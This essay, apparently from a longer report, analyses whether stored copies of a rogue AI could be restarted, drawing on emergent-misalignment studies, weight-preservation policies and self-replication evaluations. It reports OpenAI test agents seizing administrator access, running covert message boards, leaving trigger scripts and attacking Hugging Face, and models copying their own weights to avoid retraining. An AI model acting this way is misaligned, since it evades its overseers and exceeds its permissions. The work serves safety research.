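A file of weights contains no description of what any of its numbers does. An investigator can compare the file with an earlier version and see which layers changed most. But whether the model lies, or looks for ways to escape its machine, depends on what the numbers do together when it processes a particular text. Even the tools for looking inside a model mostly examine its activations, the intermediate results of the calculation, which exist only while it runs.

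Researchers can run a model without letting it act. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examines three models with emergent misalignment, which means that harmful training on one narrow subject (here medicine, finance or sports) made them behave badly on others too. In one test, the models only rated text that already existed. The researchers took a bad answer and a good answer to the same question and measured how likely the model was to produce each:

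shift = [log P(bad) − log P(good)] after the harmful training − [log P(bad) − log P(good)] before it

A positive shift means the training moved the model towards the bad answer. In each of the three models, nine of the ten pairs set aside for checking shifted that way. All the bad answers came from the medical model, so the test is less informative about the other two. In another test, the models wrote eight answers of their own to each of 168 questions, and 27% to 35% of the answers were misaligned.

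Running either test on a rogue AI would not count as restarting it, because the model has no tools and stops after each answer. But a rogue AI would presumably have done its damage over days, using tools. To reproduce that, investigators would have to give it a harness, a goal and time, preferably on a disconnected computer with fake websites and bank accounts. The more realistic the run, the more it resembles a restart, until isolation is the only difference. Isolation can fail, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Researchers can also breach it themselves, for example by copying a program the model wrote onto an ordinary laptop.

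### Misaligned models made for study

Researchers can also make their own misaligned models, which they call model organisms, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists breed for experiments. In 2025 Turner, Soligo and colleagues published a set with their paper *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. The smallest has about half a billion parameters and would fit on a phone.

For many purposes, a model organism is a good substitute for a rogue AI's weights, and anyone can download one legally. But small models may not have the faults of large ones. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tried to produce emergent misalignment in 12 open-weight models, training nearly all of them twice. Only two large models, with 671 billion and 235 billion parameters, became misaligned both times. None of the models with 8 billion parameters or fewer showed a clear effect. A researcher who wanted to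 understand a rogue AI the size of GLM-5.2 could therefore argue that they needed its own weights. A rogue AI's fault would also be an accident that nobody had yet explained, unlike the fault in a model organism, which somebody put there on purpose.

### The 1918 influenza virus

Biologists faced a similar choice in 2005. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed roughly 50 million people, and nobody isolated the virus at the time. Decades later, researchers recovered fragments of it from preserved tissue, including tissue from the frozen body of a victim buried in Alaska, and worked out its complete gene sequence. Like a stored copy of an AI, the sequence was only information, and it could infect nobody until a laboratory built the virus from it.

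Researchers argued for rebuilding the 1918 flu virus because its genetic sequence did not explain why it was so deadly. *Pathogenesis of the 1918 Pandemic Influenza Virus* reports that the genes had none of the features scientists associated with high virulence. Terrence Tumpey, a microbiologist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), therefore assembled the whole virus and compared it with versions that had some modern genes. The whole virus killed every mouse it infected, some within three days, and was at least 100 times as lethal as a version with five of its eight genes, according to CIDRAP News' *Scientists recreate 1918 flu virus, see parallels with H5N1* (2005). The paper on the experiment, *Characterization of the reconstructed 1918 Spanish influenza pandemic virus* (2005), attributes the virulence to the genes acting together, which is hard to see in a sequence.

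According to Jordan, in *Ask a CDC Scientist*, only Tumpey had permission to handle the virus, and he worked alone after normal hours in a high-containment laboratory. He took antiviral drugs and would have quarantined himself at home if he had developed symptoms. The researchers destroyed the virus when they had finished. Tumpey told Evans (2018), in *100 Years After the Great Pandemic*, that "we didn't want it sitting in the freezer". They could have made it again with fresh approval.

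A US government advisory board on biosecurity unanimously supported publishing the results, and health officials hoped that publication would draw more scientists into preventing the next pandemic. Taubenberger, Baltimore and colleagues argued in *Reconstruction of the 1918 Influenza Virus* (2012) that the work had been worthwhile. For example, it had helped to show that the 2009 pandemic strain was closely related to the 1918 virus and that older people already had some protection, so the first doses of vaccine could go to the young. They also reported that no adverse events had occurred. Taubenberger had led the sequencing, so the assessment is not disinterested, and some of the benefits came from the sequence rather than the live virus.

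Critics objected to both the experiment and its publication. CIDRAP News reports that Richard Ebright, a bacteriologist at Rutgers University, thought the researchers had built perhaps the most effective bioweapon known and had given others the procedure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research* describes a middle position of doing the work but keeping the sequence and experimental details secret. A second group did rebuild the virus, so Tumpey did not remain the only person with access. According to *1918 Influenza the Mother of All Pandemics* (2006), a descendant of the 1918 virus that had vanished from the human population in 1957 came back from a laboratory freezer in 1977 and was still circulating almost thirty years later.

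The freezer case seems the better warning for stored copies. A careful, authorised study is probably one of the safer ways to run a rogue AI, but it leaves a working copy with people who may later forget about it or change jobs. Publishing the weights so that other teams could check the findings would be much worse, because nobody could take the weights back. The investigators can instead share results and recorded activations, or let outside researchers work on the isolated machine.

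### Companies that promise to keep copies

A developer might also have promised to keep the weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to preserve every model it releases or uses significantly in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons include users who value particular models, research on older models and the possibility that models have interests of their own. It also cites safety, because some Claude models took misaligned actions in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. A model that expects its weights to be kept may have less reason to act this way.

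The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other labs. The commitment makes no exception for a model that goes rogue, although Anthropic could hardly refuse a government order to destroy such a model.

Anthropic wants to be able to make its old models available again. It retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, but paying users can still talk to it and developers can request access. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* adds that, at the model's request, the company gave it a newsletter for its reflections, which staff review and post by hand. This is weak evidence that a company would revive a rogue AI, because Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly for being its most aligned model at release, and partly because users loved it.

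Cost is also a reason to leave models in storage. Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to the number of models. In the comments on the forum version of *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, one reader suggested restarting old models occasionally to better satisfy their wish for self-preservation. Another replied that this would have most of the costs of running them full-time and few of the other benefits.

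A company that keeps a rogue AI's weights knows where the copy is and has suitable machines nearby, so it lacks only a reason to restart it. A bankruptcy or takeover could transfer the weights to someone who has a reason, and Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights does not cover what happens to them after the company is gone.

### Deals with misaligned AIs

Some safety researchers would go further and promise an AI something in return for its cooperation. In Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris consider an AI that secretly has its own goals but is too weak to have much chance of taking over. A company could offer to pay it for admitting to those goals, ending any sabotage and reporting the security holes it knows about. The payment would be a donation to a foundation whose trustees would represent the AI's interests.

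Most of the money would stay invested until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the bargain. They would need its weights and records to check this, so the foundation might have to make sure someone stored them. The AI and the trustees would decide together how to spend the money. Stastny and colleagues mention running copies of the AI in a data centre as one use.

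Such a restart would be legal and could last indefinitely. At the rents Peterson found, an eight-chip server costs between about $270,000 and $760,000 a year, so an endowment of $5.4 million to $15.2 million earning 5% could pay for one permanently. Under the proposal, though, the AI could not spend the money on anything harmful, and the trustees could not do anything that was illegal or actively endangered humanity. An AI that had already escaped would presumably have broken the deal. It is less clear what the foundation would owe an instance that had kept its promises while another instance of the same model escaped from a different data centre. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* raises the problem that an agreement with one instance may not bind the others.

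Little evidence so far shows that payment changes what models do. Transformer describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it didn't want to do and offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Claude accepted more than 75% of the time, and they donated the money. But the offer affected its behaviour no more than a chance to raise its objection with Fish, who leads Anthropic's model welfare work.

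Alexa Pan, who studies deals with AIs at Redwood, expects AIs to be wary of such offers because researchers so often deceive them in tests. Deleting an AI's weights after promising to store them would confirm that suspicion, so a company might feel obliged to keep a copy even when that looked unwise. But if the promises worked, fewer AIs would try to escape. That could justify keeping a few more copies in guarded storage, provided that the company promises only to store the AI and not to run it.

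### Hobbyists who want an AI nobody controls

At least one person has set up an AI agent with the goal of destroying humanity, apparently to see what would happen. In April 2023, an anonymous user gave that goal, along with world domination, to an agent called ChaosGPT. It combined OpenAI's models with an early agent harness called Auto-GPT. ChaosGPT searched the web for powerful weapons, posted boastful tweets about its plans and accomplished nothing else. OpenAI could have cut it off at any time because it depended on the company's servers.

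Others have more serious reasons. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) comes from artificial life, a field that tries to create lifelike processes in computers. It describes a program that copies itself on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. The program is far simpler than a language model, but the researchers' stated goal is to create an agent that lives for itself, "not as a tool for humans". They put an early version of the program on a test network in 2022.

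For *Trustless Autonomy* (2025), Hu, Liu and Rong interviewed founders, developers and experts about why people deploy AI agents that they can no longer control. Much of the appeal is that users don't have to trust whoever set an agent up, because that person can no longer interfere with it. This would be a good reason to build a payment service that way, but it wouldn't be much of a reason to have a rogue AI run it.

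The best-known attempt is Spore.fun, an experiment started by Marvin Tong of Phala Network, a company that provides secure computing for blockchains. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), each agent has its own cryptocurrency token and can create two child agents once its tokens reach a total value of $500,000. Agents that perform badly die out. The experiment produced at least three generations, but people decided much of the outcome by buying the tokens and voting on what the child agents should be like. An agent therefore survived for as long as speculators found it entertaining, so a notorious rogue AI might do well under the same rules.

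Most such projects achieve much less. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines ERC-8004, a system for registering AI agents on blockchains, and finds that most registered identities never become active agents. On Ethereum, 53% of identities lack even the link that should lead to a description of the agent, compared with 37% on Base and 9% on BSC, two other blockchains.

An agent with its own money still depends on whoever runs its servers, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that they can switch those servers off. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study agents that could pay for and extend their own operation without human help. They call such agents a near-term possibility, but acknowledge that people still treat most agents as programs that a user launches and directs. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) looks further ahead, to agents that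 keep running after their owners die.

Hobbyists are therefore enthusiastic about AI that nobody controls, but they have achieved very little with it. Most of them would probably be content with a published model and a dramatic prompt, as ChaosGPT's creator was. The few who wanted an actual rogue AI might treat it more recklessly than a criminal would, because they would be restarting it in order to give it money and remove the off switch. The software is no longer much of an obstacle. OpenClaw, a free harness that became very popular in early 2026, lets people give a model continuing access to their files, messages and accounts.

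### How many people run models themselves

Researchers from two security firms, SentinelOne and Censys, have roughly measured how many machines already run models outside the big companies. They searched the internet for publicly reachable computers running Ollama, a free program for using open-weight models on one's own hardware. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that they found 175,000 in 130 countries over 293 days. A persistent core of about 23,000 machines, or 13%, accounted for most of the activity. Nearly half of all the machines were set up to let the model use tools, for example to run code.

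The Hacker News (2026) notes that some of the exposed machines were on cloud networks and others on residential ones, and that a little over 30% were in China. The count leaves out machines that their owners have properly closed to outsiders, which are probably the majority. It may also include some homes twice, because a home connection's address can change.

At least tens of thousands of people could evidently load a small model today, but few of them could load one the size of GLM-5.2. Unless the rogue AI was small or someone had compressed it drastically, the number of private machines able to run it would be closer to the number of eight-chip servers than to 175,000.

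### People who do not know what they are running

Someone who downloads a model usually identifies it by its file name and description, which the uploader writes. The weights contain no reliable label. A file can include a note about where the model came from, but anyone can edit or delete the note without affecting how the model runs. Asking the model is also unreliable, because chatbots often give the wrong name when their training text was full of conversations with another chatbot.

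Models also change as people pass them on. Users compress them to fit their graphics cards, train them further, or merge two into one by averaging their weights:

merged weight = a × weight in model A + (1 − a) × weight in model B

Here a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of each model goes into the mixture. Merging normally works only if both models have the same structure, and it works best if they share an ancestor. A rogue AI that escaped from a company with closed models would have few relatives in circulation, so hobbyists would be unlikely to mix it into something else. One that started out as an open-weight model could have hundreds of harmless relatives, so somebody could easily include it in a merge by mistake, and the people who used the result would have no reason to suspect anything.

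People have probably already run stolen weights without knowing it. Some of those who installed image-generation packages built around NovelAI's leaked model must have thought they were using ordinary free software.

A simple way for model-sharing sites to check for known copies is to compute a hash, a short code derived from the whole file. Identical files have the same hash, so a site can block an exact copy within seconds of its upload. But changing a single number in the file changes the hash, as does ordinary compression, so this check misses most altered versions.

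The other check compares the models' weights. Models that different companies trained from scratch have largely unrelated weights, while a model that someone has only trained a little further stays very close to the original. A close match is therefore strong evidence that one model was derived from the other. To make the comparison, the site or someone it trusts needs the rogue AI's weights, or detailed measurements of them, which gives the authorities another reason to keep a copy. The check is harder if the rogue AI was itself a version of an open-weight model, because it then has to distinguish the rogue AI from all the other versions. And if somebody trained a fresh model on the rogue AI's answers, the new model's weights might show no connection to it.

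Even a definite match would not establish how a copy will behave, because further training or merging may have weakened the tendencies that made the original dangerous. Users could try to judge the copy by its behaviour. In the experiment on emergent misalignment, the lowest rate of visibly bad answers was 27%. At that rate, someone who asks ten questions has a 96% chance of seeing at least one bad answer. At a rate of 1%, the chance is about 10%. A rogue AI that had passed its developer's tests would probably have a rate closer to 1%, and its worst behaviour might appear only during long tasks with tools.

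Suppose 1,000 people download a small copy of the rogue AI that is listed under a false name, and use it as the owners of the exposed Ollama machines use their models. About 130 would keep it running for a long time. If tool use is as common among them as among the other downloaders, roughly 65 would let it use tools, and so would restart a rogue AI without deciding to. This estimate is crude, because a machine set up for tools may never give the model anything important to do. The unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic holder acts, is no help here because these holders don't know they have a decision to make.

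Fewer people would restart a large copy unwittingly. Anyone with the eight-chip server it needs is probably running a business, and would normally ask where a model came from before relying on it. But a hosting company that didn't check could offer the copy to thousands of customers at once.

Many unwitting users would replace the copy as soon as a better model came out, perhaps within a few months, and would never find out what they had been running. They would have no reason to report it, so investigators might not learn of the restart unless the copy did something conspicuous.

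## Whether running machines would start a stored copy

A stored copy can also start running without anyone choosing to start it, because much of the software on an ordinary server exists to start other software. When the server boots, a service manager launches each program on a list. A scheduler launches others at set times, such as a backup at two every morning. In a large data centre, an orchestrator does this for thousands of machines. It keeps a list of what should be running, compares it every few seconds with what is running, and starts whatever is missing.

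An orchestrator restarts a program that investigators have stopped, just as it restarts one that has crashed. If investigators ended a rogue AI's process on a rented cluster but left it on the orchestrator's list of programs to keep running, the orchestrator would load the weights from disk again, and the AI would be back within minutes. To prevent this, the investigators would have to delete the AI from the list or disconnect the machines.

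Some software loads models only on request. Ollama, the free program for running open-weight models at home, reads a stored model into memory when a request names it and unloads it after a few minutes without further requests. A copy in an Ollama library is a passive file most of the time, but any program on the machine can load it by requesting it. If that program is a harness that gives the model tools, the request restarts the rogue AI.

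Restoring a backup may be the most likely way to start a rogue AI by accident. The drive in the technician's drawer holds a backup of a customer's disk. If it covers the whole disk, it could include the AI's weights, its harness, and the settings that launched it at startup. If the customer's server failed, the technician might restore it from the drive, and the server would boot with the rogue AI running, provided it still had enough memory. Nobody has documented a rogue AI returning this way, but technicians restore servers from old backups every day.

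All these programs work from a list, a schedule or a name that somebody entered beforehand. None searches for models to run, so the dangerous copies are those that still have their startup settings.

AI companies also have test systems that start new agents in bulk. Staff choose a model and a set of tasks, and the system starts an agent for each task. In July 2026, OpenAI resumed a series of tests in this way after a security problem, and the new agents soon resumed what the old ones had been doing.

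### The message board at OpenAI

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. Some of the 898 tasks are probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of them have never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. One of the few things they could reach was an internal store of software packages, which they all shared.

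In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in this store. By the end of June, agents taking ExploitGym had given themselves administrator access to it, and on 4 July they used it so heavily that it broke down. OpenAI took the store offline the next day and replaced it on 6 July with an empty one, which erased the notes. On 7 July, OpenAI approved new experiments, and its researchers launched tens of thousands of agents.

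*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that the agents were exchanging unauthorised messages again by the afternoon of 8 July, within about 20 hours of the first launch in METR's data. That night another agent set up what became the main message board. About 1,200 agents used it over the following days, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

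The new agents had none of the old notes, but OpenAI had trained the model behind most of them while the earlier board existed. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded improvised ways of communicating, which probably made the idea of a message board more obvious. The founder of the main board took about seven hours to go from creating its first folders to using folder names as messages. This looks more like a learned tendency than a memory of the old board, and erasing the notes could not remove a tendency stored in the model's weights.

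Notes mattered more on 9 July. The founder had used much of its budget, the amount of computing OpenAI allowed it, when another agent with the same task and a far larger budget appeared on the board and asked for the founder's notes. The founder posted a file of its findings, and the newcomer went on to direct hundreds of other agents. The newcomer was already running when the two met, and the founder kept working afterwards, so this only partly resembles an AI appointing a successor. Later that day, the founder tested a technique that other agents had developed.

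On 19 July, files carried over to a different model. In a separate test, agents regained administrator access using keys and code that earlier agents had left in readable parts of the store.

| Later agents | What they got from earlier agents | Who or what started them |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that rebuilt the board, 8 July | Tendencies learned in training, but no notes | OpenAI researchers, after the approval of 7 July |
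| The founder's successor, 9 July | A file of notes | OpenAI's experiments (it was already running) |
| Agents of a different model, 19 July | Keys and code left in the store | A separate OpenAI test |

In each case, OpenAI's staff or test software started the later agents. The earlier agents affected what the later ones did but did not launch them. This fits Newport's view of such agents as simple programs that a company runs and is responsible for. OpenAI resumed its tests two days after finding that agents had taken over the store, and without that decision there would have been no second board.

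The same thing could happen after the takedown of a rogue AI. A developer that blamed a bad prompt or a leaky test system might fix that and run the model again. The copy would have no record of its earlier plans but could reinvent them if they came from its training.

### Scripts that outlast the agent

Some of the agents also wrote scripts that resemble a trigger. The scripts were meant to find out how OpenAI's software would score the agents, which it did only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped. Each script waited for the scoring program to open a certain file and then posted a message to the board. Early versions went off by accident when the agents touched the file themselves. Later versions worked, and on 11 July one revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scoring program.

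Two agents also agreed to look after each other's work. Each ran a script that kept checking whether a modified program was still in the store and unchanged. METR understands that the aim was to keep the program there even if one of the agents crashed.

These examples show that AI agents will leave small programs behind to act for them, and will arrange for others to maintain a file. The agents did this to pass a test, and the programs did little more than send messages and check files. A program meant to start a stored copy of a large model would also have to find suitable hardware.

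An AI might get around this by using automation someone else has already set up. From 9 July, agents in one of the tests replaced a trusted program in OpenAI's store with their own version. Any test machine that OpenAI's system then started or restarted with that program could have fetched the agents' version and run it automatically. OpenAI found no evidence that this happened. In principle, an AI could get a company's own servers to start a model the same way, although a model file is so large that it would be much easier to notice than an ordinary program.

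### How well an AI can set up a model

A running AI that wanted to start a stored copy on another machine would have to gain access to the machine, transfer the weights and get them running. Palisade Research tested all three steps together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. Excluding runs in which the model refused the task, Anthropic's Claude Opus model released in May 2025 succeeded 6% of the time, and the one released in February 2026 succeeded 81% of the time.

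| Model | Runs | Got full control of the computer | Transferred the weights | Got the model working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 (81%) |

All three versions took over the computer nearly every time. The improvement came in transferring the weights and getting them to run, which matters most for starting a stored copy. OpenAI's models improved too, from no successes with GPT-5 to success in 33% of the runs that GPT-5.4 didn't refuse. GPT-5.4 refused the task in 46 of 82 runs, so it succeeded in 15% of all runs.

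The Claude and GPT models installed an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B, whose weights Palisade had placed on the first machine. They did not copy themselves, because their own weights stay on their companies' servers. Their part of the experiment was therefore closer to starting a stored copy than to self-replication. Some open-weight models did copy themselves. In one demonstration, a single prompt led a 27-billion-parameter model to spread from a computer in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

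The security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compared many of the test environments to "soft jelly". He told The Guardian, as Futurism reports, that the results might look far less frightening in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. Palisade acknowledges most of these limits in its paper. Each target had one easy flaw and no defences, and it stored login details where real web applications rarely keep them. The prompt also specified which computer to attack, and that computer already had suitable chips. Palisade expects the main difficulty outside the laboratory to be finding vulnerable machines with such chips.

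How much monitoring would help depends partly on how often the AI fails. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability s, and that each failed attempt has a probability d of alerting defenders, who then stop the AI for good. If it keeps trying, then

P(success before defenders stop it) = s ÷ (s + (1 − s) × d)

If one failed attempt in ten raises the alarm (an invented figure), an AI with Opus 4's success rate would succeed before an alarm 39% of the time, and one with Opus 4.6's rate would do so 98% of the time. If half of failed attempts raise the alarm, those chances fall to 11% and 90%. Success rates would be lower against real targets, and defenders could also notice a successful attempt. Still, monitoring that would usually have stopped the older model might rarely stop the newer one.

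Anthropic's experiments of October 2026 covered weaker hardware. Tom's Hardware reports that a model with 9 billion parameters set up the software for running a model on eight of nine types of hardware, from small Nvidia boards to Macs and data-centre chips. Centrum.cz's Czech article *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* adds that when the model passed notes from one attempt to the next, its success rate rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%. A running AI could presumably also start a stored copy more easily if somebody had saved setup notes with it.

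In a separate test, GLM-5.2 had to spread through eight simulated Android devices. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. However, it installed Llama 3.1 8B on them, a model roughly a hundredth of its own size. GLM-5.2 itself ran on a server elsewhere because the devices could not hold it. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help.

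Tom's Hardware objects that these results fall well short of a small model spreading by itself, since none of the models that fit on the devices could do the work. Anthropic had also removed some security measures for the test. The experiments did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres either, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026). Anthropic nevertheless projected that small models could become capable enough by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

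Even a very large network of household devices would run a large stored copy poorly. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* mentions Kimwolf, a network of more than 1.8 million hijacked Android devices. A network of about that size could hold about 133,000 copies of a model, by Anthropic's estimate as Centrum.cz reports it, but would have no more computing power than about 40 Nvidia H100 chips (five eight-chip servers). More than 3,000 copies would have to share the power of each chip.

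The evidence suggests that an AI able to reach a small stored copy could probably get it running on whatever machine was available. There is less evidence about a copy the size of GLM-5.2. The largest model that the agents installed in either set of experiments had 122 billion parameters, about a sixth as many as GLM-5.2.

### Whether an AI would want to

In all of these experiments, the researchers told the models to do it, so the results don't show whether an AI would start another model on its own initiative. Palisade's paper reviews earlier work on a related question, whether models try to copy themselves. In one experiment, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. In another, more than half of the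 models tried to copy themselves when they were under operational pressure and had access to a system that made it possible.

The UK's AI Security Institute reported that models made no spontaneous attempts to copy themselves in its evaluations, even though their measured ability to do so rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Most of the attempts that researchers have seen came when a model had a specific reason to copy itself, such as a threat of replacement or retraining. A running AI would seldom have such a reason to start a stored copy, because leaving the copy alone would not harm the running AI.

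An AI might instead act for the other model's sake. Researchers studying "peer preservation" have begun to test whether models will act to save other models. But an AI can only protect a peer it knows about and can reach, and it probably wouldn't know about a copy that survives only on a forgotten drive.

The agents at OpenAI made considerable sacrifices for one another. Some agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn from the results. One coordinator told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Another agent hesitated to end its run early because it had a very large budget left, but the others persuaded it to.

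This is good evidence that agents will cooperate without instructions, but weak evidence that they would revive a model. The agents were working on a common problem, and most of what they shared might have helped many of them pass. METR had an AI label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face in the hour when the most agents joined. It found an interest in the scoring system in 97 and a wish to help peers or the group in 21. METR did not check the labels in detail. The agents' willingness to end their own runs also suggests that staying in operation mattered less to them than the test did.

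Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR suspects that an outside process killed them. In its account of the next two days, the remaining agents found that their stolen passwords no longer worked and turned back to OpenAI's software store. METR mentions no attempt to bring the coordinators back. The remaining agents may have had no way to do so, since OpenAI controlled the launches.

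METR's earlier Frontier Risk Report concluded that in February and March 2026, AI agents inside the leading companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments (groups of agents running without the company's permission), but not robust ones. In the summer incident, agents controlled part of OpenAI's software store for nine days before the company took it offline. That is longer than many people would have expected, but controlling a store is not the same as keeping a model running unnoticed.

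### Why it would choose an old copy

Even an AI that wanted more running instances would usually have easier ways to get them than starting a stored copy. If it could reach its own weights, it could copy those. Otherwise it could download a published model. Some of the agents in Palisade's tests did this after noticing that the model they had to install was available on Hugging Face, although nobody had suggested it. The researchers who built a prototype AI worm, described in Scientific American, also used a model that anyone can download.

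A stored copy would be more attractive to an agent that runs on a closed model and can't access its own weights. Such an agent stops as soon as the company cuts it off. If it knew that somebody had stolen an older copy of the same model, starting that copy might be its only way to continue independently. It would have to do so before the company cut it off, or set up a trigger to start the copy afterwards.

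A rogue AI might also want a helper that would not refuse. Qwen3.5-122B, the open-weight model that Palisade used as its payload, refused to carry out the first attack itself in 77 of 124 runs. A copy of the rogue AI would have the same dispositions as the original, so it would probably cooperate. But an AI that can find an old copy can presumably also find one of the many published models that people have altered to stop refusing.

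The last possibility is that an agent starts a stored copy by accident, whatever its motives. People increasingly ask agents to install software for them, and someone might tell an agent to set up the best free model that fits on their computer. The agent would choose by name, description and test scores, much as a person would. If somebody had uploaded a small copy of the rogue AI under a false name, the agent could install it, connect it to tools and report that the job was done. An agent that works quickly and asks few questions might make this mistake more often than its user would.

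### What a takedown changes

Shutting down the rogue AI's running copies removes the machines most likely to start a stored copy, since an unrelated AI is unlikely to know where the stored copy is or to share its goals.

OpenAI's experience suggests that investigators should not assume too quickly that they have shut everything down. By 23 July its teams had reported shutting down everything that used the family of models behind the attack, and had locked away the weights. Six days later, on 29 July, they found and shut down one more version, which had been running with little traffic on the company's own systems. A rogue AI spread across several hosting firms in different countries would be considerably harder to track down.

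The company then moved the weights to restricted storage, removed the copies it could find from their original locations, and began changing the encryption keys. METR's investigators could not run the main model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. The same steps would be a reasonable way to deal with the known copies of a rogue AI, but they would not affect copies that the company doesn't know it has.

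Unrelated AIs would remain after any takedown, as would people the rogue AI had recruited earlier. Anthropic's researchers, quoted by Cybernews, expect "a future awash with agents running on all types of hardware", including some outside human control. Few of these agents would have any reason to look for one particular rogue AI. But as far as anyone knows, the agents that regained administrator access on 19 July weren't looking for anything another model had left behind when they found useful keys and code and used them. An AI that came across a capable model with working setup notes, on a machine able to run it, might similarly start it.

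A takedown can make this less likely by removing the notes, passwords and startup settings as well as the weights. Hosting firms would also need to check any backup that predates the takedown for those settings before restoring a server from it.

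## How often restarts would happen and what would follow

How many restarts to expect in a year depends on how many copies survive the takedown, how often somebody comes across one, and how many of those people go on to run it:

restart rate = number of copies × yearly chance that someone finds a given copy × chance that the finder runs it

Nobody has measured these quantities for a rogue AI, so all the inputs here are invented. Suppose that 200 copies survive, most of them on forgotten drives and in old backups. Each year there is a 2% chance that someone finds any given copy, and 5% of finders run the copy. On average, people would then find four copies a year and restart 0.2 of them, or one every five years.

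If restarts happen independently and at a steady rate, then

P(at least one restart) = 1 − e^(−rate × years)

where e is about 2.718. Over ten years the expected number of restarts is 2, and the chance of at least one is 86%. Most restarted copies would probably not last, because the restarter would run out of money or interest, or the police would turn up. If each restart has a 5% chance of establishment, meaning that the copy gains enough resources or backing to last or to leave lasting successors, the chance of a lasting revival within ten years is about 10%.

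| Event | Expected number per year | Expected number in ten years | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone finds a copy | 4 | 40 | over 99.9% |
| Someone restarts a copy | 0.2 | 2 | 86% |
| A restarted copy lasts | 0.01 | 0.1 | about 10% |

The 5% chance that a finder runs the copy is the chance of meeting all of the last four conditions for a restart, from wanting the copy to keeping it running. A 47% chance of meeting each one would give about 5%. The 5% figure is probably too high for a copy the size of GLM-5.2, since few finders could get an eight-chip server. It may be too low for a copy that fits on a gaming graphics card.

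Small errors in the three inputs also multiply into a large one. If each input is too high by a factor of three, the true rate is one restart in 135 years. If each is too low by the same factor, the rate is more than five a year. The calculation is therefore not much use as a forecast, but it shows which changes would matter.

The number of copies is a poor guide to the danger. Perhaps one person in fifty years would find a given drive in a drawer, whereas 1,000 people might download a single copy from a file-sharing network in one year. If one in 1,000 downloaders ran it with tools, that copy would cause one restart a year, five times as many as the 200 drives and backups combined. Tracking down ten of the drives would prevent only 0.01 restarts a year.

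The model also keeps the number of copies at 200 for the whole decade, though drives fail and companies delete old backups. If half of the remaining copies disappeared every three years and nobody made new ones, the expected number of restarts in ten years would fall from 2 to about 0.8, and the chance of at least one from 86% to 54%.

### When finders think alike

The 86% figure assumes that each finder decides independently. As with the unilateralist's curse, that assumption is doubtful, because finders would face much the same news, laws and hardware prices. Suppose public feeling about the AI is equally likely to be such that no finder would ever run a copy or such that 10% of them would. The average is still 5%, and the expected number of restarts is still 2.

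If nobody is willing to restart a copy, the chance of at least one restart over ten years is zero. If 10% are willing, restarts happen at a rate of 0.4 a year, and the chance is 98%. Averaging the two chances gives 49%.

The chance of a lasting revival falls only from about 10% to 9%. In this example, there would seldom be more than one lasting revival in a decade anyway, so it makes little difference whether they would come in clusters. Shared opinions therefore affect the chance that anybody ever restarts the AI much more than the chance that it comes back for good.

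Shared opinions also make quiet years informative. If five years pass without a restart, the probability that nobody is willing rises from 50% to 88%:

P(nobody willing, after 5 quiet years) = 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × e^(−0.4 × 5)) = 0.88

The expected rate for the following year drops from 0.2 to about 0.05, so a government could reasonably spend less looking for old drives. But it would have to be fairly confident that nobody had restarted a copy in those years, because people who run a copy without knowing what it is would not report it, and a criminal certainly wouldn't. Opinions can also change.

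### A running AI that knows where the copies are

So far the finders have all been people, but a program can also prompt a copy, and a surviving instance of the rogue AI might have a list of the copies in its notes. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, described only the human case in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI bot’s rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers*, where she said that even the most sophisticated agent will "sit there dormant until a human being prompts it".

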